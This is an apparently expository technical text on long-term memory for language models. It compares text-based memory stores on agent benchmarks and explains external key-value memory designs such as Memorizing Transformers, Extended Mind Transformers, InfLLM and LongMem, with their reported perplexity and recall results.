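These numbers only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Full history clearly beat ACE, and it beat the notepad with both models. But Mem0 matched full history in the paper and was ahead of it on the leaderboard, while Claude Code was level or nearly level with it. A good text store can apparently preserve most of what a model would have learned from the full record, though some can lose more than half of it.

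Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying knowledge over to the first problem after the environment changed, while full history and Claude Code adapted better to new conditions once they had some feedback. Writing notes may force a model to pick out what is general, but Asawa and colleagues also found that memory systems kept false generalisations and outdated beliefs.

The result in the top row fits the missing-store argument least well. Even with its history available, the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and in the series on clinical studies it learned almost nothing. A better store can't fix that, because the model already had the information and failed to draw the right lesson from it. The 25 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the failure, because a perfect score in the database series would require answering without a single exploratory query,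 which no newcomer could do. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for comparison.

The benchmark provides little evidence about sessions like the Heron project. Its series contain tens of problems, up to 120, and Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments may run much longer. The tested models are also getting old, since in late November 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard was Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April.

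### Other tests, and newer models

Whether memory helps depends heavily on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task series, covering coding, online research and reasoning about language. The controlled series were built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while the ordinary series did not guarantee this. Memory designs that performed similarly on the ordinary series differed clearly on the controlled ones, at least in how well they learned new things. On ordinary series and unfamiliar tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse.

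*ContinualSkillBench* offers similar evidence. It has five subject areas with 100 connected tasks each. Working through the tasks in order generally improved results, but the amount varied widely by model and subject.

Qin and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of notes matters. In one series of forecasting tasks for energy systems, each task began with a new session, and agents could pass on only short written cards. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, how confident the agent was, and when the advice might fail. Some agents received cards from earlier tasks in the same series, some received cards from an unrelated series, and others received none.

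Compared with irrelevant cards, relevant ones improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points but lowered their time-averaged scores. With Sonnet 4.6, relevant cards made the first solution worse and raised the time-averaged score. Final results hardly changed for three of the four models and got worse for GPT-5.6-Sol. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 working on a weaker type of forecasting model. The experiment was small, but it suggests that accurate, relevant notes can be unhelpful.

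*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is larger and closer to office work. Professionals wrote 120 tasks with five levels each, and later levels build on earlier ones. One task begins with a review of an old chip design and ends with a customer document about its faults. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average, before moving to the next level. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42 per cent of the levels with one attempt at each and 48 per cent with feedback and a second attempt.

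With one attempt, Opus 5 passed the first level in 79 per cent of tasks but completed all five in only 20 per cent. Having to pass five levels in a row would produce most of this fall even without forgetting. Among the tasks that reached each level, the pass rates were 79, 62, 76, 67 and 80 per cent, with no downward trend. The totals are therefore not evidence of forgetting, although some could be hidden because easier tasks are more likely to reach the later levels.

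The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models and a second attempt, the agent framework Hermes-Agent passed 28 per cent of levels on average, while OpenClaw passed 17 per cent. But the frameworks differ in more than memory, and the benchmark did not include agents that started each task afresh, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to memory.

Public results for the newest models are scarce. Epoch AI has tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on a card game, which each model plays eight times to learn and twice for a score. In September 2026, Epoch stopped publishing its charts of how much models learn from game to game, and it now does that analysis internally.

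### The fourth premise, narrowed

The fourth premise is false as stated. Text stores supply information that outlasts the context window, and where researchers have compared them, the better ones perform nearly as well as giving the model the full history.

The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that deployed models lack a medium-term store that works the way attention does, which is close to what Newman wanted. In current products, once text has left the window, the model gets it back only if a summary or note included it, or if something triggers the right search. Attention needs no trigger because it checks every token it can reach. A text store can also hold a skill that nobody has put into words, such as sorting the 200 alarms, only as a set of examples.

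These benchmarks can't show whether models would do better work with a medium-term store. Asawa and colleagues left out methods that update weights during use, and the other comparisons also involve agents that remember through text and files. A fair test would use a session several times longer than the context window and compare a good text store with a memory that the network itself can search.

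## Attention over an external key-value memory

An external key-value memory keeps a transformer's keys and values after their text has left the context window, so attention can still search them. In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) built a language model with such a memory by combining ideas that researchers had been trying separately since 2014.

### From memory networks to kNN-LM

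Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, put each sentence of a short story in its own memory slot. To answer "Where is the milk now?", their network scored every stored sentence against the question and picked "Joe left the milk". It then searched again, using both the question and that sentence, and picked "Joe travelled to the office". A last component turned these into the answer, "office". Training required labels marking the supporting sentences for each question.

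Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, did without those labels. They gave each sentence two vectors, one for matching the question and one for passing on, and used a softmax to weight the sentences instead of picking one. Gradient descent could then train the whole network from questions and answers alone. The two vectors are a key and a value, though the paper doesn't call them that, and *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes a transformer's attention as a store in the same tradition. On questions that needed two supporting sentences, reading the memory twice instead of once cut the error rate from 62 per cent to 16 per cent, and a third read cut it to 14 per cent.

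Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, added a memory to a finished LSTM without any further training. At each word, their neural cache saved the network's hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far, together with the word that came next. To predict a word w, it compared the current state h with each stored state hᵢ:

p_cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ h·hᵢ), summed over the entries whose next word was w

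Here θ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. The final prediction mixed the cache's probabilities with the model's own, in fixed proportions:

p(w) = (1 − λ) p_model(w) + λ p_cache(w)

With 2,000 entries, the cache reduced perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles from 99.3 to 68.9. The cache works because words recur within a document. "Tiger" makes up 2.8 per cent of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers, but only 0.0037 per cent of Wikipedia as a whole.

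The fixed λ was a weakness. Grave and colleagues also had the model predict the last word of passages from novels. The cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138 on a set where more than 83 per cent of passages already contained that word, but raised it from 94 to 129 on a control set where only 14 per cent did. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) then enlarged the cache to millions of entries in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, using approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest vectors without comparing the query with every stored vector.

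*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) moved the memory into the attention layers. The model processes a long text in segments and keeps every layer's hidden states from the previous segment, so that attention can use them too. Each layer extends the reach by one segment. With 12 layers and segments of 512 tokens, a prediction can in theory depend on text about 6,000 tokens back. However, the oldest information arrives only through the vectors of tokens in between, so the exact words may be lost. The model also has to encode the distance between tokens instead of their position in a segment. Otherwise, the fifth token of the old segment and the fifth of the new one would get the same position encoding.

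Transformer-XL drops the oldest states. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) compresses them into a second, coarser memory, with one entry for every two old ones in its test on books. Perplexity per word was 33.6, compared with 36.3 for Transformer-XL. The best compressor learned to preserve what attention was retrieving from the old states, so it could discard whatever attention no longer used, possibly including a server name last mentioned on Monday.

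The kNN-LM in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) returned to reading from memory at the output, but its store covered the model's entire training text. The store held 103 million pairs, each made up of a context vector and the word that followed. For each prediction, the software found the 1,024 nearest contexts and mixed their next words into the model's prediction, much as the neural cache did. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 18.65 to 16.12.

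In another test, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens and gave it a searchable store of about 3 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The store helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. But *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that, among models of up to 774 million parameters, kNN-LM helps smaller, weaker ones more. The same store may therefore improve a current model less than these early results suggest.

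| Design | What it stores | Where the model reads it | What happens to old entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory networks | Sentences | Before it produces the answer | The first version kept them all |
| Neural cache | Hidden states and next words from recent text | At the output | Dropped once the cache is full |
| Transformer-XL | Hidden states from every layer | In every attention layer | Dropped |
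| Compressive Transformer | The same, with older states compressed | In every attention layer | Compressed, later dropped |
| kNN-LM | Context vectors and next words from a fixed collection of text | At the output | Kept |
| Memorizing Transformer | Keys and values from one layer | In that layer's attention | Dropped once the memory is full |

### How a Memorizing Transformer writes and reads

The main model of Wu and colleagues had 12 layers, about 200 million parameters and a context of 512 tokens. Only the ninth layer could use the external memory. The model read each document from beginning to end, in five steps per segment:

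1. The lower layers process 512 tokens with ordinary attention.
2. In the ninth layer, each head computes queries, keys and values as usual and attends to the local context. This gives V_local.
3. Each head also uses the same queries to search its external memory. For every token, the search returns the 32 stored pairs whose keys best match the query. The head attends to these 32 pairs in the usual way, giving V_memory.
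4. A gate combines the two results, and the remaining layers process them.
5. The software adds the segment's keys and values from the ninth layer to the memory. If the memory is full, the oldest pairs make room.

Each of the eight heads runs one search per token, so a 512-token segment involves 4,096 searches. Unlike document search, these searches run without anyone deciding to look something up, so a request to "install the update" could in principle retrieve an earlier remark about payroll.

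Using one layer also keeps the memory small. With eight heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, the keys and values take 4,096 bytes per token. The largest memory that Wu and colleagues tested held 262,000 tokens, or about 1.1 gigabytes. The three million tokens of the Heron project would take about 12 gigabytes, and twelve times as much if every layer had its own memory.

The gate is a weighted average:

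V = g · V_memory + (1 − g) · V_local, with g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ)

Each head has its own b, a single number that training adjusts. If b is 2, then g is 0.88. Suppose the memory returns (4, 2), the value of "Heron" in the first section's example, and the local context returns (1, 0). The output is 0.88 × (4, 2) + 0.12 × (1, 0), or about (3.64, 1.76). In the experiments, most heads came to rely almost entirely on the external memory.

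Once training ends, g is the same for every token. The softmax also distributes all the attention among the 32 results, however poorly they match. A head with a g of 0.88 therefore takes most of its output from the memory even when nothing there is relevant. The neural cache's fixed λ had a similar problem, although a transformer can compensate through its other heads and later layers. Wu and colleagues note that making the gate depend on the token would be easy, but they did not test this.

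The model also gets no direct information about when it stored an entry. Wu and colleagues left out position information for retrieved entries because earlier experiments suggested that it matters little at long range. That may be true of novels, but if the user renamed the server on Wednesday, the attention scores would not favour the newer name unless the keys contained some trace of the change. Weston and colleagues handled this in 2014 by training their network to compare when it had stored two sentences, because answering a question such as "Where is the milk now?" requires knowing the order of events.

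### No gradients into the memory

Wu and colleagues treat the stored keys and values as constants, so no gradient flows into them. Training could in principle adjust the keys so that later queries find them more easily, but it would then have to recompute every stored key and value with the current weights at each step, which would take a lot of computation for a large memory.

The model can still learn to query the memory better, because gradients reach the queries. The weights that produce keys and values get gradients only from the use of those vectors within the current segment, so training never directly optimizes a key to be easy to find 50,000 tokens later. The method works anyway, presumably because the features that identify a passage 300 tokens later still identify it after 50,000.

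Reusing old vectors causes another problem, called staleness. The model's weights change after every training step, so the stored keys were computed with older weights than the current queries. With segments of 512 tokens, keys can be up to 16 steps old in a memory of 8,192 tokens and about 512 steps old in a memory of 262,000.

Weston and colleagues had anticipated this problem, warning in a footnote that stored vectors "would go stale" during training, so they stored the original text and converted it again when needed. Wu and colleagues kept the vectors and reduced the effect of staleness in two ways. They normalised keys and queries so that old and new keys have the same length, though their directions can still drift apart. For the largest memories, they first trained the model with a smaller memory, then continued for 20,000 steps at full size, because some models that began with a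 large memory had ended up worse, and they suspected staleness was the cause.

The stored keys and values don't go stale during ordinary use, because the model's weights stay fixed. But like a saved KV cache, they might not work with a new version of the model.

### Clearing and forgetting

Each document had its own memory, which the software emptied before the next document began. Treating a session as a document would keep Heron separate from another customer's Osprey. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider can easily clear sensitive information from such a memory, but not from weights. The design passes all five tests for a medium-term store, as long as the session fits in the memory.

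The Heron project would not fit in the largest memory they tested. Since the memory drops its oldest entries first, Monday's sentence would be among the first to go, regardless of its importance. *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (Anokhin, Yasafova et al., 2026) replaces this rule with learned updates that depend on the content of a small key-value memory. The model predicted text better than similar models with the oldest-first rule, and it found planted items in tests where those models failed. But the comparison on text only covered memories of up to 128 entries, and the design prevents training on all positions of a sequence in parallel.

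### How much the memory improved predictions

Wu and colleagues tested the model on mathematics papers, books, long web articles, code repositories and formal proofs for the proof checker Isabelle. They joined each repository's files into one long document, so a function's definition could be far from its use. The table gives perplexity per token. "Cached tokens" are the keys and values of the preceding text that every layer keeps, as in Transformer-XL.

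| Context | Cached tokens | Tokens in external memory | Maths | Books | Web | Code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 0 | 3.29 | 13.71 | 17.20 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| 512 | 0 | 8,192 | 2.49 | 12.29 | 14.42 | 2.09 | 2.19 |
| 2,048 | 0 | 0 | 2.69 | 12.37 | 14.81 | 2.22 | 2.39 |
| 512 | 0 | 1,536 | 2.61 | 12.50 | 14.97 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 0 | 2.42 | 11.88 | 14.03 | 2.10 | 2.16 |
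| 2,048 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 2.33 | 11.84 | 13.80 | 1.98 | 2.06 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 65,000 | 2.26 | 11.37 | 13.64 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

The largest reduction in perplexity on mathematics papers, from 3.29 to 2.49 (0.40 bits per token), comes from a comparison with a weak model that could see at most 512 tokens. When the model already had a context of 2,048 tokens and a cache of the same size, adding the same memory reduced perplexity only from 2.42 to 2.33 (0.05 bits per token). This smaller reduction is still real, since repeated runs of similar models varied by only about 0.01.

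In that stronger model, a memory of 65,000 tokens reduced loss by 0.22 bits per token on code, 0.12 on proofs and 0.10 on mathematics papers, but only 0.06 on books and 0.04 on web articles. One would expect this pattern from a memory that retrieves individual tokens, because code and mathematics reuse exact names over long distances.

The middle two rows of the table compare models that can each attend to about 2,048 previous tokens. One attends to all of them in every layer, while the other attends to 512 in every layer and reaches the remaining 1,536 only through the external memory. The model with the memory did better on three of the five kinds of text and slightly worse on the other two. Wu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers don't necessarily need distant text and that gradients into the memory matter less than one might think.

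The comparison somewhat favours the memory, though, because a model without a cache begins each segment with no earlier tokens to attend to. On average, its tokens can attend to about 1,024 earlier ones, compared with about 1,800 with the external memory.

Further tests used mathematics papers, a context of 512 tokens and a cache of 512. Adding 8,192 tokens of memory lowered perplexity from 2.67 to 2.37, and increasing the memory to 262,000 tokens lowered it to 2.26. The first step reduced the loss by 0.17 bits per token, while the second reduced it by only 0.07 even though it made the memory 32 times as large. Few of the papers were longer than 262,000 tokens, so a larger memory could not have helped much.

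The position of the memory layer also mattered. Perplexity was 2.36 with the memory in layer 6 and 2.37 in layer 9, but 2.40 in layer 3 and 2.43 in layer 12. This may be because low layers do not yet represent "Heron" as the name of a server, while little computation remains after the top layer to process what was retrieved. Adding a second memory layer did not help, perhaps because predictions in ordinary text rarely require two distant facts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found repeated reading very important for questions that do.

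The benefit of external memory persisted in models with up to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics papers, a model with 8,192 tokens of memory matched the perplexity of an ordinary transformer five times its size. Both had a context of 2,048 tokens and neither had a cache, so a stronger baseline would probably have narrowed the gap. Even at equal perplexity, the larger model may be better at reasoning and the smaller one at repeating names.

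The memory slowed training from 0.2 seconds a step to 0.25 seconds with 8,192 stored tokens and 0.6 seconds with 65,000. Wu and colleagues also found that a model with a billion parameters could learn to use a memory after it had been trained without one. Another 20,000 steps, 4 per cent of the original number, produced 85 per cent of the improvement.

### Which tokens benefited

The gain from a larger memory was concentrated in a small percentage of tokens. Wu and colleagues compared the same model with memories of 8,192 and 32,000 tokens on a randomly chosen mathematics paper of 22,000 tokens. The predictions were identical for the first 8,192 tokens, because the smaller memory had not yet filled up. After that, the larger memory helped on average. Predictions for most tokens changed little, a few improved greatly, and some got worse, perhaps because additional entries had pushed a useful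 one out of the top 32.

The tokens that improved most were usually rare words, such as people's names, citations and function names, whose earlier uses were too far back for the local context. The name Heron on Thursday is this kind of token. Perplexity makes such gains look small because it averages over all tokens. In the strongest model, the 65,000-token memory saved 0.10 bits per token on mathematics papers. If 2 per cent of the tokens accounted for all of that, the saving on each would be 5 bits, making the correct token 32 times as likely, enough to raise its probability from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2.

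The researchers also examined what the model retrieved. In one proof, it had to complete the name "orthonormal_system" and retrieved the definition from more than 21,000 tokens earlier. They checked by hand ten cases in which the model predicted the name of a lemma, a proved statement that later proofs can cite. In eight, it had retrieved the body of the right lemma, and in the other two, text close by. So the search could match a name to the mathematics it stood for, as well as to earlier uses of the same word.

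Ten cases is a small sample, and this model had two memory layers of 32,000 tokens each. All the numerical results measure next-token prediction. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer questions about what it had read, or whether document search would have done as well.

### Why 32 entries can be enough

Reading 32 entries out of thousands gives nearly the same result as reading all of them if those 32 would have received most of the attention. The possible error is easy to calculate.

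Let ε be the total share of attention that full attention would give to the dropped entries. Let h be the average of the kept values, weighted by their shares, and t the same average for the dropped values. Full attention then produces

(1 − ε)h + εt

A softmax over only the kept entries leaves their proportions unchanged and scales them up to a total of one. Top-k retrieval therefore produces h, and the difference between the two outputs is

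ε(t − h)

Let C be the length of the longest value vector. An average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them, so neither h nor t is longer than C, and they differ by at most 2C. The error is therefore at most 2εC. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound and several tighter ones.

Consider two invented cases, each with 10,000 stored entries and k = 32:

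| | Concentrated attention | Diffuse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | One entry scores 14 higher than all the others, which are equal | All entries score the same |
| Share of the 32 kept entries | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Share of the dropped entries, ε | 0.8% | 99.7% |
| Greatest possible error, 2εC | 1.6% of C | 199% of C |

In the concentrated case, dropping 9,968 entries hardly changes the output. In the diffuse case, the bound is almost useless, since two vectors of length C or less cannot differ by more than 200 per cent of C anyway. The actual error depends on the values. If they were all similar, t and h would be nearly equal. If they were independent random vectors with an average of zero, the average of 32 would typically be about 18 times as long as the average of all 10,000, so the output would be mostly noise.

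One entry is enough to answer a question about Heron, but some questions require many. Suppose a head has to estimate what fraction of the user's 200 alarms were serious, and all 200 match its query equally well. It can read only 32, in effect an arbitrary sample. If 25 per cent of the alarms were serious, the estimate would typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

The bound measures how closely top-k retrieval approximates full attention, but full attention isn't always better, because a shorter list limits dilution. If "Heron" scores 6.9 higher than each of 9,999 equally scored competitors, it gets 9 per cent of the weight under full attention but 97 per cent when only the best 32 entries are kept. Here ε is 91 per cent, so the possible error is large, yet the shorter list is much better for recalling the name.

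The concentration of attention varies by model and by head. Tzachristas and colleagues measured it in BERT, an older and much smaller model than today's leading systems. Keeping only the top 16 entries dropped an average of 16 per cent of the attention in texts of 128 tokens and 26 per cent in texts of 512. Dropping no more than 1 per cent in the longer texts would have required keeping 206 entries, or 40 per cent of the text. In a test on shorter texts, some heads needed only one or two entries while others needed nearly all of them.

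The model of Wu and colleagues learned with a limited number of entries from the memory and could adapt to the limit, whereas BERT had learned to use full attention. Thirty-two entries were enough, at least for predicting ordinary text, since increasing the number to 128 or 256 lowered the model's perplexity only from 2.38 to 2.37.

The bound also assumes that the search finds the best 32 entries. The approximate search that Wu and colleagues used found about 90 per cent of them, missing roughly three per query. This does no harm if the missed entries hardly matter, but if one of them is the high-scoring entry in the concentrated case, ε rises from 0.8 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The researchers saw no significant loss of quality when they switched to less accurate searches, which suggests that typical predictions suffer little. However, an average over all tokens could hide an occasional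 failure to find the one entry that contained the name.

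## Adding a key-value store to a model already trained

The Memorizing Transformer was trained to use its external memory, but most models in use were not trained with one. A developer who adds a key-value memory to such a model must assign positions to the retrieved tokens, because attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The developer must also decide whether all layers or only some will search the memory, and keep the search from returning keys that match the query but belong to irrelevant text.

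*Extended Mind Transformers* (Klett and Ahle, 2024) presents methods that need no training. The models are long out of date, but the experiments still give a good idea of what a trained model can do with keys and values from outside its context window. The name comes from a 1998 essay by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who count a notebook as part of the memory of a man with Alzheimer's disease because he relies on it so constantly.

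### What position to give a retrieved token

Many models, including Meta's Llama family, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key at its own speed as position increases. In Llama 2, the slowest pair turns by 27 degrees over the model's window of 4,096 tokens. If the key for Heron came from three million tokens back, that pair would have made about 55 full turns relative to the query, and the model was not trained on rotations that large.

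Klett and Ahle leave retrieved keys unrotated. If the model rotates the query as usual, an unrotated key looks like the key of a token at position 0, the start of the window. They also tested MPT-7B, which instead uses ALiBi, a scheme that lowers each score in proportion to distance. For this model they placed every retrieved token one position away, so the penalty had little effect.

Other designs make similar choices. *Focused Transformer* (Tworkowski, Staniszewski et al., 2023) had already used position 0 for the memory keys of its LongLLaMA models, built from an open copy of Llama. *InfLLM* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2024) set the distance of every retrieved token to the length of the local text, about 4,000 tokens.

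Like the Memorizing Transformer, all of these methods keep distances within the range seen in training but discard the order of what they retrieve. Even the words of one retrieved sentence share a position, so any information about their order has to come from the stored vectors.

### Caching, searching and pruning

An Extended Mind Transformer works in three steps:

1. The software runs a document through the model in overlapping windows and saves the keys and values from every layer. In the main recall test, each window held 3,072 tokens and began 512 tokens after the previous one. This distance is the stride.
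2. When the model later processes a token, each attention head compares its query with the stored keys by cosine similarity and picks the best few, between 3 and 12 in the main experiments. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a key can't win just by being long.
3. The head attends to these memories and to the local text in a single softmax, using the ordinary dot products. There is no gate. Each token can attend only to the memories that its own query retrieved.

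Because the windows overlap, nearly every token has a reasonable amount of text before it when the model computes its key. The model also has to process the same text several times. A 16,000-token article takes about 26 windows, or 80,000 tokens of computation, though only once per article. A stored key reflects at most the 3,071 tokens before it. If the user said "call it Heron" and had last mentioned the server 10,000 tokens earlier, the key would contain nothing about a server.

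Retrieving too many memories made the generated text worse, so Klett and Ahle added two filters. The first ignores memories whose cosine similarity to the query is below 0.25. It helped MPT most, but in rotary models even useful keys can have low or negative similarity. The tests described below did not use this filter. The second deletes the memories of special tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of a text. It was crucial for Llama. Many models give the first token of a text heavy attention whatever the query, so if the store held many of these markers, they would probably crowd out useful entries.

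### Perplexity on Wikipedia articles

Klett and Ahle compared three ways for Llama-2-7B to handle a long article. The truncated model saw only the last 2,048 tokens. The extended model saw the same tokens, and each query could also retrieve three memories from the earlier text. The third version had the whole text in its window. Different input lengths involve different stretches of text, so only perplexities in the same column are comparable:

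| Llama-2-7B | 2,560 tokens | 4,608 | 6,656 | 8,704 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 6.21 | 6.29 | 6.38 | 6.48 |
| With external memory | 6.09 | 6.03 | 6.06 | 6.14 |
| Everything in the window | 5.10 | 10.05 | 49.66 | Not available |

At 8,704 tokens the memory saved 0.08 bits per token, a modest gain for a method that needs no training. In the first column, Llama 2 could process all 2,560 tokens without the memory, and its perplexity was far lower when it did. Three memories per query are a poor substitute for text that fits in the window. The truncated model was also given only half the text it could have used, so a fairer baseline might have reduced the gain at 8,704 tokens.

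### Wikipedia articles with false answers

To test recall, Klett and Ahle needed answers that the models could not have learned in training. They took questions about Wikipedia articles and changed the answers in the text. For example, they replaced Lee Hazlewood with Terry Allen throughout the article on the song "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" and then asked who wrote it. A model got the point only if it answered "Terry Allen".

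| Model | How it got the article | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | External memory | 38.6% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | In the window, with positions compressed to fit | 42.7% | 42.0% | 33.5% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on long texts by Together AI | In the window | 37.3% | 40.6% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Document search | 50.2% | 47.3% | 44.5% | 45.1% |
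| Llama 2 70B | Document search and external memory | 59.3% | 53.1% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | In the window | 52.3% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 43.3% |

For the small model, the memory did worse than the window on short articles but nearly twice as well on the longest ones, where fine-tuning on long texts did slightly better than the memory.

For the large model, adding the memory to document search raised accuracy by 7 points on average, and the combination beat GPT-4 by 6. Better searching can't explain all of this gain, because the memory added the most points on 2,000-token articles, where document search already returned essentially the whole article in five passages of 500 tokens. The memory may have strengthened the article's influence against what the model had learned about Lee Hazlewood. The prompt may also have helped, since the models with a memory got a worked example and the chat models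 they were compared with did not. Klett and Ahle also report that neither document search nor the memory alone consistently beat GPT-4.

### Tracing an answer to its source

For each word the model writes, the software can list the stored tokens that the model's layers retrieved most often. In *Supersizing Transformers*, an earlier article about MPT-7B, Klett and Ahle stored a paragraph about the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck and asked the model when he became a French citizen. Without the memory, the model answered the late 1950s. With five memories per query it answered "early 1960s", with six "early 1970s", and with seven the correct year, 1971. An answer that keeps changing as the model retrieves more is a sign that the model was unsure. The software could also highlight which tokens the model had retrieved while writing "1971".

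Klett and Ahle call these causal citations. They improve on document search, which can report only which passages went into the prompt, but "causal" is too strong. Retrieval shows only that a head could use an entry. To learn whether the answer depended on it, a developer would have to delete the entry and ask again. A citation for one word also doesn't show that the rest of the sentence is correct. For example, the answer with seven memories placed Grothendieck's birth in France, but he was born in Germany.

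### Training a model to ignore other texts

Tworkowski and colleagues measured how easily irrelevant keys distract an ordinary transformer. They let one attention layer attend to earlier text from the current document and from several others. With d documents available, the model gave the current one about 1/d of its attention, no better than chance. For 64 documents, that would be less than 2 per cent. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to tell documents apart, because it rarely requires the model to choose between them.

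Their remedy, called crossbatch, puts segments of many different documents in each training batch. In the memory layer, a token attends to the previous segment of its own document and to segments of unrelated ones, at first up to 8 documents in total and later 64 or more. The objective is still to predict the next token. Since the unrelated text seldom helps, gradient descent adjusts the keys so that queries find the right document more easily. The model computes all these keys in the same step, so gradients can reach them, whereas the Memorizing Transformer treats its stored keys as constants.

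The researchers fine-tuned the same base model with both methods and tested it on code. Extending the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the perplexity of the Focused Transformer from 6.72 to 5.32 and that of the Memorizing Transformer from 8.10 to 7.26. The Focused Transformer improved more, by 0.34 bits per token compared with 0.16, even though crossbatch never trained on more than about 2,000 tokens of one document at a time.

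A session store holds only one user's text, but three million tokens of log files and code from different servers could be just as distracting.

### Retrieving blocks instead of single tokens

Another way to avoid irrelevant keys is to retrieve whole passages. Xiao and colleagues divide the stored text into blocks of 128 tokens. The search checks only four tokens in each block, the ones whose keys got the highest average scores from the tokens just after them, so it compares 32 times fewer keys. The model then attends to every token in the selected blocks. Mistral-7B loaded 96 blocks, or about 12,000 tokens, alongside 4,000 tokens of local text.

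In a test where the model must look up one entry in a very long list of key-value pairs, InfLLM scored 96.8 per cent with Mistral-7B, while document search scored 13.2. Document search relies on embeddings, which capture meaning but are of little use for telling arbitrary strings apart. On questions about long texts, where meaning matters, InfLLM raised Mistral's score only from 12.9 to 15.7.

The lookup result also depends heavily on the model. With InfLLM, Llama-3-8B scored 5.0 per cent. A version of Llama 3 that other developers had trained further on long texts scored 23.2 per cent by itself and 55.8 per cent with InfLLM. A memory added without training is limited by the quality of the queries and keys the model already has.

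InfLLM searches its memory both while reading the document and while answering. When Xiao and colleagues limited the search to answering, Mistral's lookup score fell from 96.8 to 85.2 per cent. This suggests that stored keys are more useful if the model could retrieve earlier text when computing them, which may help with remarks such as "call it Heron", where "it" refers to something mentioned earlier.

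Blocks of fixed length can cut a sentence in half. *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024) introduces EM-LLM, which starts a new block where a token's loss is well above the recent average, because people also seem to divide experience into events at surprising moments. It can then move the boundaries so that the keys within a block are more alike. With Llama-3.1-8B, EM-LLM scored 90.2 per cent on the lookup test, compared with InfLLM's 81. The average on the broader LongBench tests rose only from 51.1 to 51.3, so the placement of the boundaries seems to matter mainly for finding exact items.

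### One memory layer or all of them

In the results above, every layer of the Extended Mind Transformers searched the memory. Llama-2-7B correctly answered 85 of the 224 questions about 4,000-token articles when all layers searched it, 7 when only the last half did, and 9 when only the last third did.

This appears to contradict Wu and colleagues, whose Memorizing Transformer gained nothing from a second memory layer. Part of the explanation is that they measured perplexity, a less demanding measure. The last third of Llama's layers achieved nearly half of the full perplexity improvement at 4,608 tokens.

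Training probably explains most of the rest. Recall can take several steps in different layers, as it does when induction heads copy a list, and a finished model has learned to fetch information at many depths. If its lower layers can't reach the stored text, the queries in its upper layers lack the information the lower layers would have found. A model trained with a single memory layer can learn to arrange the steps around that layer.

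Klett and Ahle tried restricting the memory to the upper layers but not to a few middle layers, which might have worked better, even without training. Wu and colleagues found that the top layer was the worst place for the memory.

LongMem supports the explanation based on training. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory*, left a 24-layer model unchanged and trained a second network of 12 layers beside it. The original model's 18th layer writes the memory, and the side network's ninth layer reads it. Because the original model never changes, stored keys can't go stale during training. The researchers tested LongMem on ChapterBreak, in which a model reads part of a story and must pick the true start of the next chapter from several passages. It scored 40.5 per cent, against 28.7 for a Memorizing Transformer built on the same model and 18.4 for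 that model alone. But the side network adds 37 per cent more parameters, which may account for some of the lead.

| Design | Training to use the memory | Layers that read it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing Transformer | The whole model | 1 of 12 |
| LongMem | A side network only | 1 of the side network's 12 |
| LongLLaMA 3B | Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 3 of 26 |
| Extended Mind Llama-2-7B | None | All 32 |
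| InfLLM and EM-LLM | None | All |

With a key-value store in three of its layers, LongLLaMA 3B found a number hidden in 100,000 tokens of text 94.5 per cent of the time. Its fine-tuning used 1 per cent as much text as the original training, and its average score on short tasks stayed the same.

Using fewer layers also makes the store much smaller. Saving the keys and values from all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B takes 524,288 bytes per token, or 1.6 terabytes for the three million tokens of the Heron project. Three layers of the same size would take 147 gigabytes. Newer models need much less storage per layer, but the total is still proportional to the number of layers saved.

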